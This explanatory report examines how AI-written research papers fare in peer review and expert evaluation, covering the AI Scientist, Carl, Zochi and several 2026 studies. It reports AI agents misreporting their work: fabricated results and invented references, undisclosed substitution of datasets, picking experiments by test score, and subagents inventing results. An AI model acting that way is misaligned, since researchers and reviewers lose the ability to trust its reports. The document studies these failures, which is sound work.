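Human peer reviewers can in principle assess the research judgement that a fixed metric doesn't measure. To get this assessment, developers have an AI system write a paper, then submit it to a conference or workshop. The best-documented case is the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI built with university researchers.

### From a topic to a finished paper

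*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) divides the AI Scientist's work into four phases: ideas, experiments, writing and review. In the first phase, a language model proposes research ideas within a field the user chooses. Each proposal includes a title, a hypothesis and a plan of experiments. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and discards ideas that closely resemble published work. An idea that passes this check may still not be worth trying.

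The system runs its experiments as a tree search. Each node is one attempt at an experiment, with a plan, a program, results and graphs. A language model writes the program, and the system runs it. If the program crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it runs, a second model that can interpret images checks the graphs, and a fault such as a missing legend also makes the node buggy. The system then branches from several nodes at once, repairing buggy ones and improving working ones. A language model chooses the most promising nodes, considering the results, how training progressed and the quality of the graphs, whereas AlphaEvolve selects programs by a fixed score.

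The search has four stages: getting a simple version to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. The best node from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. In one run, the system tested whether slowing the learning of certain weights would stop a network from relying on shortcuts, such as the colour of a digit instead of its shape. It built a dataset of handwritten digits with misleading colours, tuned the strength of the slowdown, and added photographs of faces and birds. It also fixed a crash and rebalanced the data so that every combination of colour and digit appeared. The ablations varied details such as the length of the warm-up period.

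A model writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template, using the system's notes and graphs. It searches for papers to cite in 20 rounds, and the image model checks that each caption matches its figure. Producing a paper typically takes between several hours and a little over 15 hours.

### What changed after 2024

The first version, from 2024, started from a template because it couldn't write an experiment from scratch. The template was a program, written by people, that reproduced a simple training run, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare. The system then planned up to five experiments and ran them in order. Each new topic needed another template, so people settled much of the research question before the system began.

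*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the templates. It starts with something like the abstract of a grant proposal and writes its own code. It also introduced the tree search and the checks on figures. It can download standard datasets from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data, but people still have to fetch many others.

Lu and colleagues' paper, published in *Nature* in March 2026, covers both versions. It uses newer models and adds experiments on how the AI-written papers improve with better models and more computing power. To grade so many papers without human reviewers, the team used the system's own automated reviewer.

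### How the team validated the automated reviewer

The reviewer, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, reads the finished paper and writes five separate reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading conference. A model then acts as the area chair, the senior researcher who weighs a paper's reviews, and decides whether to accept the paper.

Lu and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, which publishes all its decisions. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ICLR-accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of ICLR-rejected papers that it rejects. A reviewer that rejected everything would score 50%. For a human comparison, they used a 2021 experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers independently.

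| Reviewer | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR papers from 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

The model couldn't have seen the 2025 decisions in training, so contamination explains little of its score. Lu and colleagues conclude that it performs about as well as human reviewers, but the two make opposite errors despite their similar averages. The human committee was strict, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. On the older papers it made the right decision 65% of the time, no more often than a reviewer who rejected everything. Its acceptance of a paper is therefore weak evidence that a conference would accept it.

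The reviewer's scores can still help compare papers. The AI Scientist's scores rose as the team switched to newer language models, and the models' release dates account for about half of the variation in scores. Scores also rose when the system ran more experiments. With recent models, the papers came close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop. However, the team validated the reviewer on conference submissions and then used it to grade AI-written papers. Because the reviewer reads only the paper, some of the rise may reflect more convincing writing.

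### The ICLR workshop trial

To test AI-written papers with human reviewers, Yamada and colleagues submitted three to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative and unexpected results in deep learning. ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board approved the trial in advance. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. The team agreed beforehand to withdraw any paper that passed review, because researchers had not decided whether AI-written papers belong in the scientific record.

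People made several choices before the papers reached the reviewers. The system proposed about 20 ideas on the workshop's theme. The team then changed the system's instructions to favour practical applications and got about 20 more. They picked three of the roughly 40 ideas, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. They didn't edit the text, code or results. For one paper, on detecting crop pests, they also had to download the dataset by hand, and they cut it to a tenth of its size.

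Lu and colleagues argue that this selection only saved money, since the system would have written the same papers anyway. That is true of the three papers, but a system working alone would also have to decide which of its papers are worth reading. TechCrunch's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review* (2025) quotes a similar objection from Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, who thought the trial showed that "humans plus AI can be effective". Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that they were testing whether the system could produce at least one passing paper, not how often it does.

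One paper passed, with reviewer scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's threshold and put it in about the top 45% of submissions. The other two didn't pass. The pest paper scored 3, 7 and 4, and a paper on mislabelled training data scored three 3s, according to Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment*. The organisers told the team they would in all likelihood have accepted the first paper. But because of the planned withdrawal, they never carried out the final meta-review, at which they could have rejected it, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025).

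The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main ICLR conference. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, about two would be accepted on average, but there would be a 22% chance of one or none. The trial is therefore too small to show whether these hand-picked papers were worse than typical workshop submissions.

The successful paper tested, on arithmetic expressions, whether a penalty would help a neural network combine familiar parts in new ways. The penalty didn't help and sometimes did harm, a result that suited the workshop's theme. The reviewers liked the clear analysis of the failure, but asked for better reasons to expect the penalty to work and for tests on other kinds of network and other tasks.

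When the team examined the code, they found a more serious problem, an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data, which could make the results unreliable. The paper was also unclear about which part of the network the penalty applied to, and one of its graphs contradicted its claims. The team still considered it a borderline accept for the workshop.

They gave each of the other two papers 3 out of 10 by workshop standards. The one on mislabelled data reported that a correction called temperature scaling had brought limited improvements, but the system had only written the code for it and never used it. The pest paper drew conclusions about pests from models trained separately on satellite, medical and everyday images. One workshop reviewer had nonetheless given it a 7. The team had chosen each of these papers as the best of several manuscripts, so the rest were presumably no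 better. They judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference.

### Carl and Zochi

The startups Autoscience and Intology announced at about the same time that ICLR workshops had accepted papers by their AI systems, called Carl and Zochi respectively. An ICLR spokesperson confirmed to TechCrunch that neither startup had told ICLR's leaders about its AI-generated submissions or obtained the reviewers' consent (*Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity*, 2025). ACL, a leading venue for research on language processing, later accepted a paper by Zochi to its main conference.

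| System | Venue | Submitted | Accepted | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results | 3 | 1 passed, then withdrawn | Chose ideas and manuscripts; downloaded one dataset |
| Carl | ICLR 2025 workshops | 4 | 3 | Varying amounts of work on each paper |
| Zochi | ACL 2025 main conference | 1 | 1 | Chose the field; made figures; fixed formatting and small errors; checked results and code; answered reviewers |

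Carl's papers appeared in ICLR's Tiny Papers track, according to AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025), and Undark (2026) describes their review as double-blind. Sakana AI contrasts its trial with that of an unnamed group, apparently Autoscience, whose papers were only partly AI-generated. By the group's own account, people wrote the related-work section and polished the language. Sakana AI adds that the reviewers on average recommended rejecting the group's papers, and that the track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted them anyway. Sakana AI is a competitor, but the reviews are published, so readers can check its claims about them.

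In Buntz (2025), *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically...*, Autoscience contrasts Carl's three acceptances out of four with Sakana AI's one out of three, and notes that Carl's papers went through meta-review. The difference in acceptance rates means very little, because if four of these seven papers were picked at random for acceptance, Carl would have at least three of them 37% of the time. Autoscience later reported that an ICLR 2025 workshop had also accepted a full-length paper by an improved version of Carl, for which people edited only the citations and formatting.

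Zochi's acceptance is stronger evidence because the venue was much more selective. According to ACL (2025), the main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, or about 20%. Intology reports in *Zochi Publishes a Paper* that the paper's meta-review score of 4 placed it in the top 8.2%. An earlier version had passed review at an ICLR workshop, and Zochi then improved the design and ran more thorough experiments.

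Intology says this was the first time an AI system had independently passed peer review at a conference of this rank. It says people supplied only the general field at the start, and Zochi chose the direction, ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper. But before submission, people reviewed the paper internally several times and verified all the results and code. They also wrote the rebuttal to the reviewers' objections without using Zochi.

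Those contributions matter more than the figures and formatting, because checking whether a result is right and defending it against an expert are both parts of research judgement. The acceptance doesn't show that Zochi could have done either. Intology also says it submitted only this paper because it considered the work valuable enough to publish, so people chose which result to send. The case is good evidence that an AI system can do most of the work on a paper that a selective conference accepts, but weaker evidence that it can produce one alone.

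At the Agents4Science 2025 conference, AI systems both wrote and reviewed the papers. Acceptance there depends on how well AI systems can judge research, so it isn't an independent check the way human review can be.

### A study that counted every paper

In both the AI Scientist and Zochi cases, people chose which papers to submit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, instead evaluated every paper their agents produced. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with K2.5. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, from operating systems to computer vision, for a total of 117 papers. The agents received short guidelines for each stage but chose their own research questions. They ran their experiments on a single graphics chip, and each paper cost about $9.

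The first judge was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the paper and scores it on ICLR's scale. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had it score 200 human-written papers from ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, about the same as the 5.42 they calculated for a typical ICLR submission. Codex's papers averaged 4.93 and Kimi Code's 4.24.

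Matching the human average is limited evidence of quality, because this AI reviewer could hardly tell good human papers from bad ones. It scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher. Zhang and colleagues also read its reviews and classified each as favouring acceptance or rejection. By that measure, it would have accepted 76% of the accepted human papers, 52% of the rejected ones and 41% of Claude Code's, so it rated Claude Code's papers below rejected human papers in its written reviews, despite scoring them level with typical human work.

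The same three agents then served as the second set of judges. Each reviewed all 117 papers, including its own, and could inspect the code and logs. Average scores fell for every agent, by 0.85 points for Claude Code and 0.42 for Codex, and almost all the papers were now below the acceptance threshold.

Finally, two of the researchers examined each paper together with its files and the earlier reviews. They concentrated on whether the paper was honest, since they could check that objectively, rather than on whether it was novel. The agents differed enormously:

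| Agent | Papers with results that don't match the files | Papers with invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% |

Codex's papers were the most trustworthy, but many were small pilot studies that could support only limited conclusions. Claude Code was more ambitious and spent about 13 hours on each paper, compared with about seven for Codex and four for Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Kimi Code's short working time fits its high rate of fabrication, since it left much of its computing budget unused. They also repeated the eight topics that needed a graphics chip, this time with a faster chip, and concluded that computing power was not the main obstacle.

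Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top venue. This is the judgement of the researchers and their AI reviewers; no conference reviewed the papers. Only the reviewer that doesn't see code scored the human papers, and some might also have lost points if somebody had inspected their files, so it is hard to say how far the agents were behind people. The mismatched results and invented references are serious faults however often they occur in human papers.

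Zero successes in 117 attempts is also consistent with Zochi's acceptance. If each paper had a 2.5% chance of reaching the standard, a run of 117 failures would happen about one time in 20. At that rate, a developer could expect one paper in every 40 to reach the standard. The 40 papers would cost about $360 in total, but somebody would have to identify the good one.

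## What a paper's acceptance does and does not show

Unlike a verifier, peer reviewers can assess any kind of research, including a new theory, a failed method or an unexplained pattern in data. They also judge whether a result is new and worth knowing. Reviewers at NeurIPS in 2014, for example, had instructions to consider how a paper differed from earlier work and whether others were likely to use its ideas. By passing review, the AI Scientist's workshop paper and Zochi's ACL paper passed a kind of test that no benchmark provides. How much their acceptance shows depends partly on how consistently reviewers decide.

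### How often two committees disagree

NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent its peer review is. In 2014, its programme chairs picked about 10% of the submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the results. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with about five times as many papers, without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports what they found.

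| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other turned down | 49% | 51% |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, but mostly because both rejected the same weak ones. If NeurIPS had repeated its review with a different committee, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed. In 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. The reviewers still did much better than chance. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35% of them, and each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted.

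Some of the disagreement is harmless. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of disputed papers why the committees had disagreed, 48% of the answers described the paper as borderline. But sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

The committees agreed even less on higher honours. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A developer's announcement that an AI-written paper scored near the top of a conference therefore adds less evidence than it may seem to.

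After correcting for how harshly each reviewer marked, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half of the variation in scores reflected opinions that a paper's other reviewers didn't share. Seven years later, they compared the scores with citations. They found no correlation among the 414 accepted papers and a weak one (0.22) among 680 rejected papers that they could trace. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Accepted papers have similar scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and citations are a rough measure of value. Still, the results suggest that reviewers are better at spotting poor papers than at picking out important ones.

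More recent estimates are similar. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public ICLR scores to simulate a second committee for papers from 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend even as annual submissions grew from 489 to 11,663. The method somewhat underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment, so the true figures may be higher.

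### Unreported submissions

The AI Scientist's developers reported all three of their workshop submissions, including the two that were not accepted. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that another developer could submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones.

If each paper has a chance p of acceptance, and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of n papers gets in is

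1 − (1 − p)^n

If each paper has a 25% chance of acceptance, ten submissions have a 94% chance of at least one acceptance. Even at 15%, the chance that a paper rejected by one NeurIPS committee would be accepted by the other, ten submissions have an 80% chance. An AI system can produce ten papers for around $100, while a person might need years to write that many.

This can happen even if no company hides anything. If ten companies each submit one weak paper, the chance that at least one is accepted is the same 94%, and only the companies with an accepted paper have much reason to issue a press release.

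Bayes' rule shows how far an acceptance should move a sceptic:

odds after the news = odds before the news × (chance of the news from a good system / chance of the news from a weak system)

Suppose that each paper from a good system has a 60% chance of acceptance, and each paper from a weak one has a 25% chance. A sceptic starts out 10% confident that the system is good, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the developer submitted one paper and it got in, that news is 0.60/0.25, or 2.4, times as likely from a good system. The odds become 2.4 to 9, and the sceptic is now 21% confident. The same calculation gives very different answers for other announcements:

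| What the sceptic learns | Chance if the system is good | Chance if it is weak | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One submission, which got in | 60% | 25% | 21% |
| At least one acceptance, from either one or ten submissions (equally likely) | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| At least one acceptance from ten submissions | 99.99% | 94% | 10.5% |
| Exactly six acceptances from ten submissions | 25% | 1.6% | 63% |
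| Exactly one acceptance from ten submissions | 0.16% | 19% | Below 0.1% |

A sceptic who thinks a developer may have made ten attempts will learn little from one acceptance, because a weak system would probably have produced one too. The acceptance rate is much more informative, and a low one is evidence against the system. A developer with one acceptance and nine rejections could truthfully announce that an AI-written paper had passed peer review, but anyone who knew about the rejections would conclude that the system was weak.

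The 60% and 25% figures are invented. Papers from one system often share the same faults, so ten decisions give a sceptic less evidence than ten independent ones would. The calculation also assumes that nobody selected the papers beforehand. But people chose which of the AI Scientist's and Zochi's papers to submit, so they had already done some of the reviewers' filtering in private.

### What reviewers miss

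Reviewers usually judge a paper without checking the work behind it. In *CodeScientist*, Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) note that conferences often tell reviewers they don't have to examine the code, partly because it takes so long and partly because the conferences assume that authors are trained and acting in good faith. That assumption may not hold when the author is an AI system.

Jansen and colleagues tested how much a review of this kind misses. CodeScientist, their system at the Allen Institute for AI, gets ideas from published papers, writes and runs the experiments, and reports the results. An expert picked 50 of its roughly 2,000 ideas and added brief comments. The system tried each idea five times and flagged 19 results as interesting. Three outside researchers read the system's papers on these results without the code, and a majority of them rated 13 of the 19 as sound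 and at least slightly new. Finally, a member of the team read the code and logs and tried to repeat the experiments with more data, and seven of the 13 failed this check.

Three of the seven papers reported an effect that disappeared with more data, though all three outside reviewers had rated these papers sound and new. Another paper reported that an agent did better when it built a graph of facts about its surroundings and verified the graph before using it. But in the code, the agent never used the graph and chose its actions at random. Such faults are hard to find because they may be in only a line or two of a program that otherwise does what the paper describes.

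With only 13 papers, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 77%. One of the system's developers rejected the seven papers. Nobody put human-written papers through the same checks, and some of them would probably fail too if their experiments were repeated with more data.

Some faults can't be detected from the paper alone. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested AI Scientist-v2 and a similar system, Agent Laboratory, on a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, which they invented so that neither system could have seen the answers in training. In one experiment, they gave 20% of the test examples the wrong label, so an honest method could score only about 80%. AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% in two of its ten runs. Luo and colleagues found no sign that it had looked at the test answers during training. In several runs,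 however, it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, and its papers didn't always disclose this.

Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. Luo and colleagues gave AI Scientist-v2 five candidate experiments, and it usually chose the one with the best results throughout. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate that had done worst in training and validation now had the best test score. The system had never chosen this candidate before, but now chose it 49% of the time. Choosing by test score exaggerates results in the same way as reporting the best of many runs, and a reviewer can't detect it if the paper describes only the chosen experiment.

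To see what an auditor would need, Luo and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash look for four kinds of fault in AI-written projects, half of which had the fault in question. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the code and logs too, it was right 74% of the time, but it still flagged 30% of the projects that didn't have the fault. The team had planted some of the faults by hand. Human experts might do better than this model, but they couldn't find information in a paper if the AI system that wrote it had left that information out.

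Reviewers can also mistake an old idea for a new one. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written proposals and papers were plagiarized and to look for the sources. The experts judged that 18 of the 50 (36%) had copied or borrowed heavily from earlier work without credit. The earlier work's authors confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of the 50), including three of the ten papers that the AI Scientist's developers had chosen as examples of its work.

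One proposal repeated a published method for measuring a language model's uncertainty, but called its "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers in an earlier study had assessed the proposal for novelty without noticing the overlap. Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker, also caught none of the 36 deliberately plagiarised proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave it. Their study didn't include human-written papers, so it can't show whether AI systems copy more than people do.

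The faults in papers from the first AI Scientist were often much easier to see. For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) used it to research ways to make recommendation software use less energy. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Of the seven papers it completed, four contained wrong or invented numbers, and some had missing figures or placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here". The system also labelled all 12 ideas as new, although several were well known.

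Those papers came from a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer systems check their own figures and captions. Mistakes like these will probably disappear first, because developers can see them and can build automated reviewers to catch them. If errors in the code decline more slowly, reviewers who read only the paper will find it harder to tell good AI-written work from bad.

### AI-written papers and reviews in 2026

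Conferences are also struggling to find enough qualified reviewers. According to *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026), NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 21,575 in 2025. AI seems to be part of the reason. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) applied an AI-text detector to the abstracts of NeurIPS and ICLR submissions from recent years. The scores rose over time, and rose faster among papers the conferences didn't accept. These scores don't show whether AI did the research, since many people use AI only to improve their writing. But if conferences keep accepting about the same share of submissions while the number of weak papers grows, mediocre papers will get in more easily.

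Many of the reviews are AI-written too. Pangram Labs, which makes detection software, estimated that about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated and that more than half showed signs of AI use, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026). That year, ICML added hidden watermarks to papers to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that ICML found violations in about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers in response, about 2% of its submissions. AAAI, another large AI conference, openly provided AI-generated reviews alongside the human ones.

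This weakens the main reason for sending AI-written papers to peer review, which is to get an independent human judgement. If each of a paper's four reviews has a 21% chance of being AI-generated, there is a 61% chance that at least one is. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* cites research showing that AI reviewers give higher and less varied ratings than people, and that AI-assisted reviews raise acceptance rates. A developer who reports an acceptance in 2026 would therefore need to show that people wrote the reviews. Huang's estimates stop at 2025, so they can't show whether the recent growth in AI-written reviews has made decisions less consistent.

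### The same process for human researchers

Human researchers build their careers on these same unreliable decisions, so it would be unfair to discount a single acceptance only when an AI system wrote the paper. One acceptance is weak evidence about a person too, and Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging researchers by how many papers they have at leading conferences, particularly early in their careers. One NeurIPS committee rejected half of the papers that the other accepted, so a single rejection doesn't show that an AI system can't do good research.

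Colleagues and employers can usually judge a human researcher on many papers written over several years, which reduces the effect of luck. Human researchers also leave rejections off their CVs, but a paper can take a person months, so few people could have a hundred unreported failures for one success. Beel and colleagues estimate that an AI Scientist paper costs $6 to $15 and takes about three and a half hours of human work, which makes a hundred failures feasible.

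Researchers also learn whether a result is any good by trying to use it, as developers did with Muon. A researcher who invents results risks losing colleagues' trust, and often a job. An AI system has no career to lose. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but that reputation is at little risk if nobody outside the company checks the code.

An AI system could build its own track record if people kept using its results. So far, however, developers have replaced their systems so often that a version would no longer be in use by the time other researchers had tested its work.

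### What a fair test would require

Developers could make blind review much more informative without changing what reviewers do. Before the deadline, they would register the version of the system, how many papers it will submit, how they will choose those papers and what people may contribute. The selection method matters because a random sample of the system's papers would show how good its typical work is, while papers the system picked itself would also test whether it can recognise its best work. Afterwards, the developers would publish every decision, including those on papers they later withdrew.

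The test would also need human papers from the same conference and year, because acceptance rates and reviewers change. Independent researchers would then check the code and logs behind both the AI-written papers and a sample of the human papers, and repeat the main experiments from both. Without the human sample, nobody could tell whether the AI system's hidden errors were unusual. Luo and colleagues want conferences to require code and complete logs with any AI-generated paper. An AI system can meet this requirement more easily than a person can, because software can record every experiment it runs, including the failures.

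A trial would need far more papers than those run so far. Suppose the conference accepts 25% of human papers and would accept 10% of the AI system's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developers would need to submit about 55 papers, even with thousands of ordinary submissions for comparison. At four reviews per paper, that means about 220 reviews by people who have agreed to take part. A large conference could manage this, since the 2021 experiment added about 10% to NeurIPS reviewers' workload. But most reviewers would have only a few hours for each paper and might not be experts on its question. That is why Kirgis and colleagues instead asked researchers to grade an agent's work on a question the researchers had spent months studying.

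## Giving agents a research question whose human answer is hidden

Several evaluations from 2026 give an agent a research question that people have recently answered, withhold the answer, and compare the agent's results with theirs. The people who did the original research know which approaches fail, what the data can support and roughly how good an answer is possible, and the evaluations use this knowledge. If the answer is too new to be in the model's training data and the agent can't find it on the web, the agent has to do the research itself.

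The evaluations differ in how they grade the agent's work. Kirgis and colleagues had the people who wrote the human paper review the agent's paper. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent shadows a study it can't see. Other teams measured how much of the human method's improvement the agent achieved.

### The two questions

Kirgis and colleagues took their questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. The researchers behind each paper wrote the agent's question without hinting at promising approaches, helped set a budget large enough to answer it, and graded the result.

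One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about language models' personas, the stable patterns in how they behave. The agent had to find out whether changing a model's weights lets people measure and control its persona as a position in a space of traits. It had to produce a method for shifting traits, evidence on whether traits can be shifted independently or combined, and a test on a behaviour it had not trained the model for.

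The other question, from the University of Toronto, was about models such as TabPFN, which read labelled rows from a table and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Their accuracy can drop without warning when the new rows differ from the labelled ones, as they might if a hospital started treating older patients. The agent had to design a detector that would raise an alarm when accuracy had fallen, but not when the data had changed harmlessly. The detector couldn't use the correct labels for the new rows, since in practice these often arrive late or never. It could use the model's internal workings, and it had to exploit a property of these models that ordinary classifiers lack.

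### How the runs worked

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use, credits for renting GPUs, its own virtual machine and full web access. The agents could check their remaining time and money, keep a research log and delegate work to subagents, copies of the model with their own instructions. One subagent served as a reviewer that saw only the finished paper and the NeurIPS review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

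In trial runs, agents settled on an approach too early. The team therefore told agents not to start writing in the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

People intervened three times once the runs had started:

- They patched OpenClaw, because a bug crashed its sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models.
- They extended the deadline from 120 hours to 144. Both agents had handed in drafts that their own reviewers rated as weak rejects, along with a list of what they would do with more time.
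- They asked both agents to rewrite their papers, which were too hard to understand.

The team also set up the code repositories and supplied login details, which could have raised the agents' scores but not lowered them. None of the team's interventions included advice about the research questions.

### What the authors thought of the papers

The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Shift detector paper |
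|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The personas agent fine-tuned models towards five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It then subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get a direction for each trait. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, thought the agent had picked the traits arbitrarily, and noted that its results didn't extend to a set of ten traits. The agent also measured a trait mainly by counting words from a list, such as cheerful words. A model trained on cheerful text will probably use more of those words even if little else about it has changed. The paper also reported that changing weights worked no better than an existing method,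 which adjusts the model's internal activations, when the two had the same capacity.

The detector agent tried several signals from inside the model and found that none worked. It concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". It then proposed a detector that used only the model's predictions. Nguyen recognised this as either a published method or part of another one.

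The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, and fixed every technical problem except the OpenClaw bug. When four rented machines kept crashing, the detector agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa considered one result significant, though only because it went against expectations. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

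Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the code or logs. Both agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before it reached the final paper.

### Five failure modes

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs and identified five recurring failures.

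The agents had poor judgement about what a publishable paper requires. The detector agent, for example, ran nearly all its tests on data it had shifted artificially, and used naturally shifted data only in its last experiments. Nguyen asked for more real datasets, as a conference reviewer probably would have.

They also responded to criticism without much creativity. The personas agent's paper scored 3 out of 10 in its first internal review, so the agent ran the stronger experiments requested in the review. A fair comparison with a rival method then overturned the paper's main claim. A researcher might have reframed the question or designed a better test, but the agent mostly narrowed its claims and added caveats. Africa wrote in a progress report that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". It tried a new method during the 24-hour extension, which also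 failed.

Neither agent started over when its approach failed. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that the detector was impossible. The paper went through ten rounds of AI review and got a weak reject each time. The agent could have asked a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts to take a fresh look at the problem. The agents routinely used subagents for other work but rarely for this.

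The agents managed time and money badly. The detector agent spent 41% of its $3,000 budget, and the personas agent spent just over a third of its budget. One of them declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn from human writing how much a person can do in an hour, and don't account for an agent being able to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

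Finally, the agents gradually stopped following instructions. The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. After quick positive results with the first, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

These failures overlap. The personas agent's early commitment to one method could count as drift from instructions, poor judgement or failure to backtrack. The coauthors disagree about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity or an inability to abandon an early conclusion. The list is therefore more useful as a description of what happened than as a diagnosis of five separate weaknesses.

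### AI reviewers that found the faults

The agents' own reviewers had raised many of the experts' main criticisms. One wrote that six failed signals don't establish that the model's internals are useless, which was Nguyen's main objection. Another described the five traits as hand-picked. But these comments were mixed in with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. In the study of 117 AI-written papers, the same tool barely distinguished accepted human papers from rejected ones.

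Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use AI reviews as a reward in training, much as DeepSeek used a program that checked mathematical answers. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing whether the reviewers can recognise good research would require giving them good papers as well.

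### What the coauthors had predicted

Before the runs, twelve of the study's collaborators predicted the results. They knew the scaffold but not the questions. Their median estimate of the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%, with individual answers ranging from 10% or less to 95%. Their predictions about the agents' behaviour were right in some respects and badly wrong in others:

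| Event | Collaborators who expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 | Found in both runs |
| A loop of errors the agent can't fix | 9 of 11 | Not found |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 | Not found |
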